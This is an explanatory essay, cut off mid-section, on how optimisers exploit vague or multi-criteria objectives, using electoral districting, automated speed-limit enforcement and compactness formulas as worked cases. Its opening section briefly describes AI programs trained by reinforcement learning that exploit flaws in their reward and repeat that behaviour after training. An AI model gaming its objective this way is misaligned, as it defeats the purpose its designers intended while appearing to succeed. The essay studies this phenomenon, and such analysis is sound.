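# How optimisers exploit vague and multi-criteria objectives, from electoral maps to tax law

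## What it means for an optimiser to exploit a vague objective

Specification gaming means satisfying an objective as written while defeating its purpose. A company does this when it sets up a transaction that makes sense only as a way to lower its taxes, and a legislature does it when it draws electoral districts that meet every legal condition but give most of the seats to the party with fewer votes. The term became common in artificial intelligence research, where programs trained to raise a score did so in ways their designers had not wanted. The behaviour is much older than computers, and it requires only a loosely written goal and a person or program that searches hard for ways to meet it.

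Computers matter mainly because they can search far more options than people can. A clerk with a paper map might compare a dozen ways of dividing a state into districts, while a program can compare millions. If one map in a million fits the wording of the objective but defeats its purpose, the program may well find it, and the clerk almost certainly will not.

An *optimiser* is any process, whether a program or people using one, that searches among options and keeps those that score better. A delivery firm's route planner is an optimiser because it tries thousands of orders of stops and keeps the best. The *objective* is the score the optimiser tries to raise or lower, such as total miles driven. A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable option must meet, whatever its score, such as a limit of nine hours at the wheel for each driver. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands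 in for what someone really wants. For example, the firm wants contented customers, and it counts the parcels that drivers mark as delivered by six o'clock. If drivers start marking parcels as delivered while the parcels are still in the van, that is *specification gaming*, because the count goes up while the customers wait.

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. Lawmakers can write a *rule*, which fixes in advance what counts ("55 mph"), or a *standard*, which leaves that to judgement in each case ("a reasonable speed"). A search program needs a score for each candidate, so anyone who wants it to respect a standard must first replace the standard with a countable proxy.

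When there are several criteria, an option is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative does better on one criterion without doing worse on another. A delivery plan with 400 miles and ten late parcels is Pareto-optimal if every plan with fewer late parcels needs more miles and every plan with fewer miles makes more parcels late. Many plans can be Pareto-optimal at once, and the definition gives no way to choose among them. A *weighted sum* ranks them by multiplying each criterion by a chosen weight and adding the results. A firm that counts each late parcel as five miles gives this plan a score of 450, and changing that weight can change which plan scores best.

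### Search without learning or intent

Much of the writing on specification gaming concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a policy (a function from situations to actions). The policy acts, the training procedure computes a reward, and an update makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely. If the reward has a flaw, the policy may learn behaviour that exploits it and repeat that behaviour after training, in situations that nobody scored.

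Search over candidate solutions works on whole objects instead. One part of the program proposes a complete map or timetable, another computes its score, and the program keeps or discards the candidate. It may propose candidates at random, by altering earlier winners, or by going through a list. Any exploit is in the candidate itself, which people can inspect. This helps whoever has to check the result, but only to a limited extent, because people can see an entire electoral map and still not know why its lines were drawn where they are.

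An optimiser can exploit a vague objective without learning. Suppose someone sorts a million legally valid electoral maps by the number of seats each would give one party. An ordinary sorting routine will put an extreme partisan map at the top, though the routine has no intentions and does not change from one run to the next. The map would be the same whether or not the person who chose the sorting criterion knew what it would produce. A map alone is therefore poor evidence of purpose, which American courts often ask about.

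### Nine precincts, ten maps

A very small state shows how this happens. Nine precincts, the areas in which officials count votes, stand in a three-by-three grid with equal numbers of voters. Everyone in four of them votes for party A and everyone in the other five for party B. The law requires three districts of three precincts each, every district in one connected piece, and the party with more votes in a district takes its seat. Here are the votes and two ways of drawing the districts, with the numbers showing which district each precinct joins:

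```
Votes      Row plan    Corner plan
A A B      1 1 1       1 1 2
A A B      2 2 2       1 2 2
B B B      3 3 3       3 3 3
```

Under the row plan, A wins the top two districts by two precincts to one, taking two of the three seats with four-ninths of the vote. Under the corner plan, A wins the first district by three precincts to none and loses the other two. The votes are the same in both cases, and both plans have contiguous districts of equal population. Comparing each district's area with its perimeter, a common test for sprawling shapes, doesn't distinguish the plans either, because a straight bar of three squares and an L of three squares both have area 3 and perimeter 8. Other compactness formulas do distinguish the bar from the L, but none of them takes votes into account.

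The plans differ in whose votes they waste. *Packing* means crowding a party's voters into a few districts, which the party wins by more than it needs. *Cracking* means spreading them too thinly to win. The corner plan packs three of A's precincts into one district, where two would have been enough, and leaves the fourth in a district that A loses. The row plan packs three of B's precincts into the bottom row and cracks the other two by putting one in each of the upper districts.

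There are exactly ten ways to cut the grid into three connected districts of three cells. One plan uses the three rows, one uses the three columns, and the other eight combine a straight bar along one edge with two Ls. All thirty districts have area 3 and perimeter 8. A wins two seats in four of the plans and one seat in the other six. An optimiser working for A will return one of the four, an optimiser working for B will return one of the six, and both maps will meet every condition.

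That complete list is a small *ensemble*, a set of computer-drawn maps that follow stated rules and that analysts use as a baseline for judging one map. Nobody can list every possible map of a real state, so real ensembles are large samples. The analyst counts how many maps in the ensemble favour a party as much as the enacted map does. For the row plan, the count is four in ten, which is no evidence that the map was drawn to favour the party, though a count of four in ten million would be hard to put down to chance.

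However, what counts as typical depends on the stated rules. If the top row is a town and the rules keep towns whole, three plans remain. A wins two seats in two of them, so the median rises from one seat to two. If the rules keep the bottom row whole instead, three plans again remain, but the median is one seat.

### The usual criteria, and what federal law requires

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), described computer districting in much the same terms. The mapmaker's algorithm must have two parameters, the number of districts and a range of population differences small enough to satisfy the principle of one person, one vote. The legislature then adds whatever permissible criteria it likes and ranks them. The usual ones are contiguity, compactness, keeping counties and municipalities whole, keeping together "communities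 of interest" (groups of people with shared local concerns), preserving the cores of existing districts, and protecting incumbents. Alito also listed a particular party's prospects. The Constitution does not require a state to follow any of these optional criteria, and each state decides how much weight, if any, to give them.

In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering (drawing districts to favour a party) because they are political questions. State constitutions, state statutes and Congress can still restrict the practice. In *Callais*, decided by six votes to three on 29 April 2026, the Court reinterpreted Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which protects minority voters from having less opportunity than others to elect representatives of their choice. A state now breaches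 Section 2 only when the evidence supports a strong inference that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, says the change significantly narrows the challenges that voters can bring.

### A vague term, a missing criterion, an unsettled trade-off

An objective built from such a list can be faulty in three separate ways, and a repair for one does nothing for the others.

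An objective may contain a vague term, such as "fair", which Chief Justice John Roberts discussed in *Rucho*. Fairness might mean as many competitive districts as possible, but then a slight statewide lead could give one party nearly every seat. It might mean a proportionate number of safe seats for each party, which a mapmaker can achieve only by deliberately packing and cracking voters. Or it might mean following the traditional criteria, one of which, protecting incumbents, preserves the existing balance of parties. Each reading scores a map differently, so a mapmaker who is free to choose the reading can choose the winner. The remedy is to define the term, so that everyone at least has to argue about the same number.

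A criterion may be missing altogether. The conditions in the nine-precinct example are all clear, but none concerns votes, and a sharper definition of "contiguous" would not rule out any of the ten plans. Congress tried roughly this approach in 1842, when it required contiguous districts in the hope of stopping gerrymanders, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Rucho*. Congress later added equal population and compactness, and has since let all three requirements lapse. Maryland's 2011 map, one of the two at issue in *Rucho*, shows how much room a clear constraint can leave. To equalise populations, the state needed to move about 10,000 residents out of its Sixth District. It moved some 360,000 voters out and 350,000 others in, and the seat changed parties at the next election. Either change would have met the population requirement.

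The third fault is an unsettled trade-off, where each criterion is clear but the criteria conflict. Suppose the top row of the grid is a town, the right-hand column is a river valley, and the law protects both. They share the top-right precinct, so no plan can keep both whole. A mapmaker who puts the town first can choose from three plans, two of which give A two seats. One who puts the valley first can also choose from three, two of which give A one seat. Either mapmaker can defend the choice without mentioning party. Roberts raised this difficulty when he asked how mapmakers should prioritise competing criteria. A court would have to rank the criteria and then decide how much departure from each to allow.

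The majority in *Rucho* took these difficulties as reasons for federal judges not to decide partisan gerrymandering claims. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, thought that judges could use ensembles to decide them. As Roberts summarised her proposal, a court would take the maps possible under the state's own criteria, rank them by partisan result, and measure how far the enacted map lay from the median. He objected that the baseline would depend on criteria the gerrymanderers themselves had supplied, so the same map could be lawful or unlawful depending on what its makers said they were trying to do. He also objected that the Constitution does not specify how far from the median is too far.

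The town in the top row shows that the first objection is a good one. The second is weaker when a map is extreme. A judge can condemn a map more lopsided than any in the ensemble without knowing whether the limit lies at the 75th percentile or the 95th, and Kagan wanted courts to correct only egregious cases. The majority was in effect asking for a rule, while the dissent would have accepted a standard. Roberts accepted that judges handle questions of degree in other areas, such as antitrust, but replied that statutes or the common law guide them there.

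### When the map's author writes the criteria

*Callais* gives the state's own criteria even more weight. The U.S. Supreme Court read "opportunity" in Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to mean only whatever chance a minority voter has of electing a preferred candidate under the state's combination of permissible criteria. Louisiana had added a second majority-Black district, some 250 miles long, after a federal judge found that its earlier map probably violated the Act. Under the new reading, the Act had never required that district and so could not justify using race to draw it, which made the map unconstitutional.

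Challengers usually support a Section 2 claim with an alternative map. Its makers may now not use race as a criterion, and the map must achieve all the state's legitimate goals "just as well" as the state's own map does. Those goals include a target number of seats for a party or a chosen margin of victory for an incumbent. The majority thought this demand fair because experts can now generate millions of maps and so can find a suitable alternative if one exists. It was also concerned that, where race and party preference are correlated, a litigant barred by *Rucho* from complaining about partisanship could game the law by presenting the same complaint as one about race.

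The test compares plans on every criterion at once, and the state chooses the criteria. In the grid, ten plans are possible. If the legislature announces that A should win two seats, four remain. If it adds that the town in the top row must stay whole, two remain. Protecting one more community, in the middle row, leaves only the row plan, which is the one the legislature wanted. Even a challenger with unlimited computing power will find no alternative, because none exists. Real states have far more possible maps, so a few extra goals may not narrow the choice as drastically, but each added goal or tighter target can shrink the set of qualifying plans and never enlarge it.

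By the majority's reasoning, a state would lose if its districting algorithm yielded numerous maps with majority-minority districts and it rejected them all without a legitimate reason, because the inference of racial motive would be strong. How often this will help challengers depends on what race-blind map-drawing produces. *Without the Voting Rights Act, Black Voting Power Will Shrink by Algorithm* (Marrinan, 2026) cites work by Moon Duchin and Douglas Spencer, who generated millions of maps from race-neutral inputs and found majority-Black districts badly under-represented among them. This opinion piece gives few details of their method. If the finding holds generally, an ensemble of race-blind maps will seldom supply the evidence the majority described.

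On 2 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to Alabama in *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), an interim order that let the state use its 2023 congressional map while litigation continued. The majority faulted the challengers' alternative map because it was worse at keeping a Gulf Coast community together and incumbents in separate districts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed to the trial court's finding that Alabama had departed sharply from its traditional guidelines and adopted criteria it had never used before. If she is right, the state wrote part of the objective after it knew which map it wanted. The majority did not discount the criteria for being new.

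Even an unconstrained mapmaker optimises a proxy, because maps are scored on forecasts of how people will vote. The *Rucho* majority noted that Pennsylvania Democrats, who had failed to overturn a Republican map in 2004, turned a 12–7 deficit in the state's congressional delegation into an 11–8 lead two years later. Something similar may have happened after *Callais*. WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, reported that six Southern states redrew their maps after the ruling and that Republicans failed to gain the seats they expected in four of them. Travis Crum, an election-law scholar there, attributed this largely to a surge in Black turnout provoked by the decision. He doubted that one election could settle the matter, because turnout may fall again and the states will draw their next full set of maps after the 2030 census under a much weaker Section 2.

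## Turning a speed limit into code

A speed limit is already a number, unlike electoral map criteria such as "communities of interest", which someone must define before a program can score a map. Speeding is also a strict liability offence, so a court doesn't have to establish what the driver knew or intended. Speed limits should therefore be among the easiest laws to turn into software without interpretation.

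Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", which they presented at a Stanford conference on robots and law in April 2013 and later published as a chapter of the book *Robot Law*. They asked 52 programmers to write software that would read the record of one car's journey and issue mock speeding tickets, and the programs' results differed widely.

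### One commute, 52 programs

The speeds came from the on-board computer of a late-model Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute. The researchers made a second file of realistic speed limits by hand. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reported that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point who had two weeks for the assignment. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, a philosophical commentary on the experiment, says they worked independently and had no legal training.

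The researchers told one of three groups to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. They gave the third a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had both checked for accuracy, and an oral briefing to clarify it.

The 52 programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. If the car recorded its speed once a second and spent six minutes of the hour-long journey over the limit, one program would issue 360 tickets and another none. Students in the letter-of-the-law group were especially likely to find that their programs had issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

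Every programmer had the same figures for the speeds and the limits, so measurement error can't explain the spread. They differed over what the law required once a reading was too high. The researchers concluded that results can vary this much unless a legislature or police force takes precautions, such as writing a specification and testing the software rigorously. A specification gives every programmer the same interpretation of the law, but someone still has to choose that interpretation.

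### What the number leaves open

A made-up drive shows where the choices lie. The limit is 55 mph, and a sensor records the car's speed every ten seconds for two minutes:

```
Reading    1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9  10  11  12
Speed     54  56  57  55  56  58  61  62  56  54  56  55
```

Five programmers could count the violations in five ways, each of them easy to defend:

| How the program counts | Tickets |
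|---|---|
| One ticket for each reading above 55 | 8 |
| One for each unbroken run of readings above 55 | 3 |
| The same, but a new run starts only after two readings in a row at or below 55 | 1 |
| One for each unbroken run above 60 | 1 |
| One for each unbroken run above 65 | 0 |

The last two methods build in a tolerance. Police officers usually allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they consider a ticket. Some allowance is practical, since in the experiment the Prius went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit. Automated systems already in use make similar allowances. For example, red-light cameras often have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, according to *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015).

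The first three methods have no tolerance but still give different results, because they differ on when one offence ends and the next begins. The second method ends an offence at the single reading of 55 in the fourth position, while the third treats the offence as continuing through it. A programmer might also require a minimum duration, or make the penalty depend on how long the car stayed above the limit.

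The number of tickets also depends on how often the sensor takes a reading. If it recorded the same drive every second, the first method would issue roughly ten times as many tickets. The second method's count could also change, because more frequent readings might reveal short dips below the limit that split one run into several. A city could therefore raise its fines by replacing its sensors, without anyone voting to do so.

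### Why a number still needs interpreting

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued, in a 1958 essay and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961), that a general term in a rule has a core of settled meaning and a margin of cases on which competent readers can disagree. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but readers could disagree about a bicycle or a toy car. Hart called this "open texture" and thought it unavoidable, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not decided what they would want in the cases they missed.

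A numerical speed limit makes it clear that 62 is too fast when the limit is 55, but it moves the ambiguity to what counts as one violation. The programmers had to decide that for themselves. Officers with speed guns seldom faced this question because they took a reading and stopped the car. Continuous recording produced a combination of facts that the lawmakers had not considered.

In "Rules Versus Standards" (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow treated the choice between a rule and a standard as a choice about when to give a law its content, before people act or afterwards. A rule takes more work to develop in advance, but is then easier to follow and apply. A rule therefore tends to be the better choice when the same situation comes up often, and a standard when cases are rare or unlike one another. Deciding afterwards can also help when people plan around whatever the law has already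 fixed, as with the economic substance standard in tax law.

In Kaplow's terms, a speed limit enforced by officers is only partly a rule. The legislature sets the number beforehand, and the officer decides at the roadside how much excess to tolerate and whether the circumstances excuse it. Hartzog told Ars Technica that there is "law on the books and law on the street". Hartzog and colleagues write that algorithms require people to make all the contextual decisions in advance. Someone who codes a speed limit therefore has to settle questions that the legislature left open.

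The volume of speeding cases is a reason to complete the rule in advance. *Speeding into the Future*, a legal commentary on automated traffic enforcement, reports that Washington, D.C. issued over 580,000 automated speeding tickets in 2013, while police officers there issued roughly 80,000. Deciding 580,000 cases one at a time would be far too expensive, but a questionable choice about tolerance would affect every driver the software applied it to.

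Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* suggests that computers could instead make standards more attractive. Montana once dropped its numerical limit and required drivers to travel at a reasonable speed. Critics usually complain that drivers can't tell what such a law demands, but according to the essay, this uncertainty will shrink as computers get better at searching the law and predicting outcomes. That may well be right for a driver who wants advice. Better prediction helps less with automated enforcement, because a program's prediction of what a court would find reasonable is itself a proxy, and a driver could learn to satisfy it without driving at a speed the court would accept.

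### Is a ticket for every reading a mistake?

It isn't obvious what a program gets wrong when it issues 360 tickets for one commute. The *Strict-ish liability?* commentary separates two complaints. One is that the program has the facts or the law wrong. The other is that the program has them right, but people would still prefer an official to use some discretion. If the law is meant literally, the second complaint is about the law rather than the program.

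Hartzog and colleagues answer that legislatures wrote such laws implicitly assuming that enforcement would be lenient and incomplete. Removing the leniency therefore changes the law even if its wording stays the same. They propose that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human judgement, and some inefficiency, at another. For instance, a city with automatic cameras might have people review cases before it sends out fines.

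Officers' discretion can be biased, and Hartzog and colleagues accept that consistent automated decisions can reduce that harm. Automated enforcement also seems to slow drivers down. In New York City, speeding at fixed camera locations had fallen by an average of 73 percent across 750 school zones by December 2021, according to figures cited in *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026). *Speeding into the Future* cites a 2016 study of Montgomery County, Maryland, in which drivers on roads with cameras were 62 percent less likely to exceed the limit by more than 10 mph. These results support cameras in general but don't show which tolerance to use. A city can have cameras without charging a driver for every reading above the limit.

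Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reported that the researchers said they had asked the student programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and she said yes only if she could add a secret exception for herself. The question was informal, and people may dislike any strict enforcement of laws they often break. But her condition shows how much power the writer of such a program would have.

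### Policy that nobody voted on

The law professor Danielle Citron had described that power in "Technological Due Process" (2008). When an American agency changes a rule, it must usually publish a proposal and let the public comment. A programmer who changes a rule while translating it into software follows no such procedure, and may not realise the change. The people who lose money or benefits see only the result. Citron's remedies included opening the code to inspection, testing it thoroughly, and recording the rules behind each automated decision.

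In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) report that software called the Colorado Benefits Management System asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in no statute or administrative guidance. They also report that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals so that they can submit lower bids.

Some invention of this kind is unavoidable. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) observes that regulation by code is always more specific than the legal provisions behind it, which gives developers the power to build in their own interpretation. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for legislation, reports that in France, lawyers at administrative agencies write a long specification of how they read the statute, and programmers code from that, often without looking at the statute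 itself. This makes it hard for the programmers to notice when the specification is wrong or incomplete. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, treats this as one case of a general difficulty in computer science: the machine cannot reason about law, so the programmer must make sure that the program captures both its letter and its intent.

Private firms also turn law into code. Harry Surden, the law professor who moderated the conference session, said that TurboTax, a US tax-return program, rests on many judgements about tax law that the tax authority accepts more or less without question. Shay and her colleagues warned governments against outsourcing the coding of laws, because details that look minor can change the outcome and so should be decided by someone with authority to make rules. They wanted an official body to set standards for automated enforcement,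 and they wanted the code open to examination. Public code would let drivers and their lawyers challenge a bad choice, but it would also let every driver find out exactly how fast they could go without a ticket.

### Putting a lawyer on the team

Two common suggestions for avoiding such errors are to automate only clear laws and to involve lawyers. Surden supports the first in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, arguing that legal outcomes are more settled in some contexts than in others. On this view, programmers can model an area of law if its officials have little room to reach different conclusions, as with much of personal income tax. The speed-limit experiment suggests that a law's wording alone is not enough to judge how much room they have. The wording was about as clear as legal wording gets, but traffic courts had been predictable partly because officers filtered out the odd cases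 before they reached court.

Escher and colleagues tested both suggestions. They gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code that contained both clear and open provisions. Each team had to build a tool that would ask members of the public about their circumstances and tell them how the law applied. Five teams consisted of one computer scientist, four of two computer scientists, and six of a computer scientist and a law student in the later years of training. The computer scientists were advanced undergraduates or graduate students with experience of web programming. The researchers collected over 100 hours of screen captures, along with the teams' conversations, messages and successive versions of their code.

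The tools mostly gave incorrect legal advice, even those from teams with a law student. They also tended to present the law as stricter than it was, which could lead someone to give up a protection they were entitled to. A person who trusts the tool has little reason to check. The participants did not recognise the errors and were more confident in their tools than the results warranted.

Escher and colleagues attribute much of this to training. Law schools teach students to weigh context and consequences, whereas computer science teaches them to reason within a fixed set of rules, and the mixed teams had no good way to combine the two. *Catala* proposes that lawyers and programmers work in pairs on a document that puts each piece of legal text beside its code, with the lawyer reviewing what the programmer writes. The mixed teams in the bankruptcy study had no such document, so their failure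 doesn't refute the proposal, but it makes it hard to believe that having a lawyer on the team is enough. Checking a finished tool against cases that experienced bankruptcy lawyers had already decided would probably catch more errors, because it doesn't depend on the team noticing its own mistakes.

### When drivers know the code

Both experiments were small. The speed-limit experiment had an average of about seventeen programmers per group, all from one military academy and all working on a single journey. That is enough to show that reasonable people can code a speed limit very differently, but not to estimate how much professional developers would differ. The students had no lawyer to consult, and no driver would contest their tickets. The bankruptcy study had only six mixed teams, whose legal experts were still students. The bankruptcy paper does argue that many real tools are built under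 similar conditions, with short deadlines and developers who have not trained in both fields.

The more important limit for the study of specification gaming is that nobody in the speed-limit experiment was trying to beat the software. The students wrote their programs after the commute was recorded, so the driver could not respond to them. The experiment therefore measured how far interpretations differ before anyone has a reason to exploit them.

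Suppose a city adopts a program that checks each car's speed every ten seconds and issues a ticket only after three readings in a row above 55. The programmer wanted to forgive drivers who briefly exceed the limit. A driver who knows the rule can travel at 70 for two readings, slow to 55 for the third, and repeat this all day without a ticket. Few people would bother, but route-planning software told to minimise journey times without incurring fines could find the pattern by trial and error. Allowing no more than two high readings in any five would stop this pattern, but the software would then look for the best speeds under the new rule.

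The Ethereum network runs smart contracts, programs that carry out financial agreements automatically, and some of its supporters held that the code should prevail in any dispute. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the contract behind an investment fund called The DAO and drained much of its money. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* points out that if the code is the law, unexpected behaviour in a contract is a feature and not an error, so the attacker had broken no rule. Support for treating code as law declined after the attack.

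## Defining a compact district

Many American state constitutions require electoral districts to be "compact", but few laws define the word precisely. According to *How to Measure Legislative District Compactness If You Only Know It When You See It* (Kaufman, King and Komisarchik, 2022), the usual test is little more than recognising a compact district on sight. Some legislatures have tried to be more exact and have chosen different criteria. *The Gerrymandering Jumble* (Bar-Natan, Najt and Schutzman, 2019) reports that Iowa measures the perimeter of its districts, Maine minimises travel time within them, and Idaho avoids districts that are "oddly shaped".

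Compactness matters because a district with thin arms that reach out to distant neighbourhoods was probably drawn that way for a reason, and a court may want to know the reason. Shape is thus a proxy for the mapmaker's motive or for the fairness of the result, a compactness formula is a proxy for shape, and a mapmaker can exploit either proxy.

### Four ways to measure a shape

The *Polsby-Popper score* compares a district's area A with its perimeter P:

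```
Polsby-Popper = 4πA / P²
```

A circle scores 1 and every other shape scores less. Because the formula squares the perimeter, the units cancel and enlarging a district doesn't change its score. The law scholars Daniel Polsby and Robert Popper proposed the formula for districting in 1991. It has since become the compactness measure litigants cite most often and appears in dozens of redistricting cases, according to *Discrete geometry for electoral geography* (2018).

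The *Reock score* is the district's area divided by the area of the smallest circle that contains it. The *convex-hull ratio* replaces that circle with the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the district. Both run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a more compact district.

A square with sides of 1 has an area of 1 and a perimeter of 4, so its Polsby-Popper score is 4π/16, or 0.79. The smallest circle around it has the square's diagonal, √2, as its diameter, so the circle's area is π/2 and the Reock score is 0.64. A rectangle of 4 by 1 has an area of 4 and a perimeter of 10, so its Polsby-Popper score is 16π/100, or 0.50. Its diagonal is √17, so the circle's area is 17π/4 and the Reock score is 0.30. Stretching the square into this rectangle lowers the Polsby-Popper score by about a third and the Reock score by more than half.

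With a third shape, the two measures disagree about which district is better. Suppose someone cuts tiny teeth all along the sides of the square, doubling its perimeter and leaving its area unchanged:

| Shape | Polsby-Popper | Reock | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.79 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Rectangle, 4 by 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Square with tiny teeth | 0.20 | just under 0.64 | just under 1 |

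The rectangle scores higher than the toothed square on Polsby-Popper but lower on Reock. Any rectangle gets a perfect score on the convex-hull ratio, however long and thin it is.

The fourth measure, *cut edges*, counts the pairs of neighbouring precincts that a map puts in different districts, regardless of geometry. A lower count means a more compact map. All ten plans for the nine-precinct grid have six cut edges. Tapp (2025) notes in *Revisiting Compactness for District Plans* that the common methods of generating ensembles tend to select maps that do well on such counts, whereas scores based on area and perimeter remain important in litigation.

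The two kinds of measure can disagree about a real map. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) compares New Hampshire's five Executive Council districts with an ensemble. The enacted map's average Polsby-Popper score matched the ensemble's most common value, but the map had many more cut edges than the ensemble did. The state could therefore truthfully call the map typical by citing its Polsby-Popper score, even if a challenger used the cut edges to show that it was unusually sprawling.

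### One district, many scores

Even after a court has chosen a formula, someone has to choose the data and the software. In *Gerrymandering and Compactness*, Barnes and Solomon (2018) used the district boundaries of the 114th Congress to examine how much those choices matter.

The level of detail in a district's outline makes a large difference to its compactness score. The U.S. Census Bureau publishes district boundaries at four resolutions, and the average district's outline has 8,914 points at the finest and 70 at the coarsest. A coarse outline cuts across bays and river bends, so it is usually shorter. In the coarse outline of Louisiana's First District, on the Mississippi Delta, whole bays and islands disappear. The Polsby-Popper score is affected most because it depends on the square of the perimeter. No resolution gives the true length of a coastline, since each finer one includes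 more inlets. Barnes and Solomon warn that whoever supplies the data could change the score substantially by adding a ripple to a boundary, like the teeth on the toothed square but too fine for anyone to see.

Measuring a coastal district also requires deciding whether to count water. One set of Census Bureau files extends these districts out to sea, and another stops at the shore. Including the sea adds area and replaces a ragged shoreline with a smooth line, which can make a contorted district look compact even though almost nobody lives in the added part. Barnes and Solomon recommend cropping districts to major coastlines, but this brings back the problem of how finely to draw the coast.

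Islands also complicate the measurement. In the data, 84 of 441 districts were in more than one piece. A program can draw one circle around all the pieces or a separate circle around each, and separate circles generally give a higher Reock score.

Finally, a program must flatten the Earth's curved surface before applying these formulas. Bar-Natan and colleagues proved that every map projection changes the order of some pair of regions on Polsby-Popper, Reock and the convex-hull ratio. The proof for Polsby-Popper uses the fact that a circular region on a sphere scores higher than any region inside it, while every circle on a flat map gets the maximum score of 1. If we project a circular region onto a map and draw a circle inside its image, the region inside the new circle scores lower than the original on the globe but cannot score lower on the map.

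Districts are small compared with the Earth, so the theorem need not matter in practice. Barnes and Solomon found that, in 99 percent of cases, projections designed for the contiguous United States gave scores within 0.009 of those from projections fitted to each district. But the Census Bureau's map files use latitude and longitude by default, and Bar-Natan and colleagues found that treating these coordinates as an ordinary square grid could change a Reock score by 0.1 or more in either direction. In Texas and other states with at least a moderate number of districts, the resulting ranking of districts by Reock score had almost no correlation with the ranking on the globe. The other two scores changed much less.

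For example, in central Pennsylvania, at about 41 degrees north, a degree of longitude is only about three-quarters as long as a degree of latitude, so plotting degrees on a square grid stretches every district from east to west by about a third. Two identical 3-by-4 rectangles, one upright and the other on its side, both have a true Reock score of 0.61. On the stretched map, the upright one scores 0.64 and the other 0.55.

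Barnes and Solomon then tested combinations of these choices on ten congressional districts that are widely regarded as gerrymanders. A program varied the formula, resolution and projection, with or without the districts that cover a whole state, and kept the combinations that made each district look most abnormal and most ordinary. Illinois's Fourth District was 0.34 from the average on one version of the convex-hull ratio but 0.06 from it on a version of Reock. That district and two others could look like obvious outliers or typical districts, depending on the combination. North Carolina's Fourth and Twelfth and Texas's Thirty-fifth never looked ordinary, though some combinations brought them considerably closer to the average.

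This optimiser kept the districts fixed and searched through definitions of compactness. It could change the formula as well as its settings, so the experiment overstates what an advocate could do under a statute that named one formula.

### Straight lines that favour one party

In *Partisan gerrymandering with geographically compact districts*, Alexeev and Mixon (2017) worked out how much a mapmaker could still gain if a legislature settled all these questions and every district were as compact as geometry permits. In their model, voters live around the edge of a circular state, and each is equally likely to support either party, wherever they live. A straight line through the centre divides the state into two half-discs with equal numbers of voters. These are the best possible pair of districts on perimeter, convexity and spread. The mapmaker knows how everyone will vote and can choose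 only the angle of the line.

Choosing the angle of the dividing line is enough to favour a party. If the line turns through half a circle, one voter at a time, the two districts change places, so a party that started with more votes in the first district ends with more in the second. At some angle in between, its votes must divide almost evenly. If the party leads statewide, even by a couple of votes, that angle gives it both districts. If it trails, it can usually still find an angle that wins one.

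As the number of voters grows, the probability that the mapmaker's party wins both districts approaches 1/2, and the probability that it wins neither approaches 1/(1 + e^π), about 4 percent. In the remaining 46 percent of cases it wins one. On average it wins about 73 percent of the seats, although each party expects half the votes.

That figure depends on a closely divided state, on having only two districts, and on voters whose politics are unrelated to where they live. Alexeev and Mixon therefore also tried a real state, Wisconsin. They divided it into eight districts by repeatedly cutting it with straight lines into parts of nearly equal population. In the 2016 presidential election, Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton there by fewer than 23,000 votes out of about 2.8 million cast for the two. One choice of lines gave Republicans a majority in all eight districts, and another gave Democrats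 a majority in seven.

Neither map would be safe for the party it favours. If Republicans carry every district with 50.4 percent of the two-party vote statewide, their share in at least one district must be 50.4 percent or less, and a swing of half a point would lose them that seat. A careful gerrymanderer would aim to win fewer seats by larger margins. Even so, the placement of the district lines decides who wins, although the lines are straight.

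*Lattice Studies of Gerrymandering Strategies* (2018) is more hopeful, arguing that a compactness requirement would defeat many aggressive gerrymanders because its gerrymandering program produced districts with Polsby-Popper scores about a third lower than those of symmetrical "fair" districts. Such a requirement probably would stop that program, and it would stop anyone who needs a particular oddly shaped district, but it would not stop a search that treats compactness as a constraint from the start.

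A strict compactness requirement can also block a fair map. *An impossibility theorem for gerrymandering* (Alexeev and Mixon, 2017) shows that a small efficiency gap, meaning that the two parties waste similar numbers of votes, is sometimes possible only with bizarrely shaped districts.

### Pennsylvania's tidier replacement

On 22 January 2018 Pennsylvania's supreme court struck down the state's 2011 congressional map as a partisan gerrymander. It told the legislature to send the governor a replacement by 9 February, with compact districts of equal population that respected county and municipal boundaries. Two Republicans, House Speaker Michael Turzai and Senate president pro tempore Joseph Scarnati, submitted a map on the last day without a vote in either chamber.

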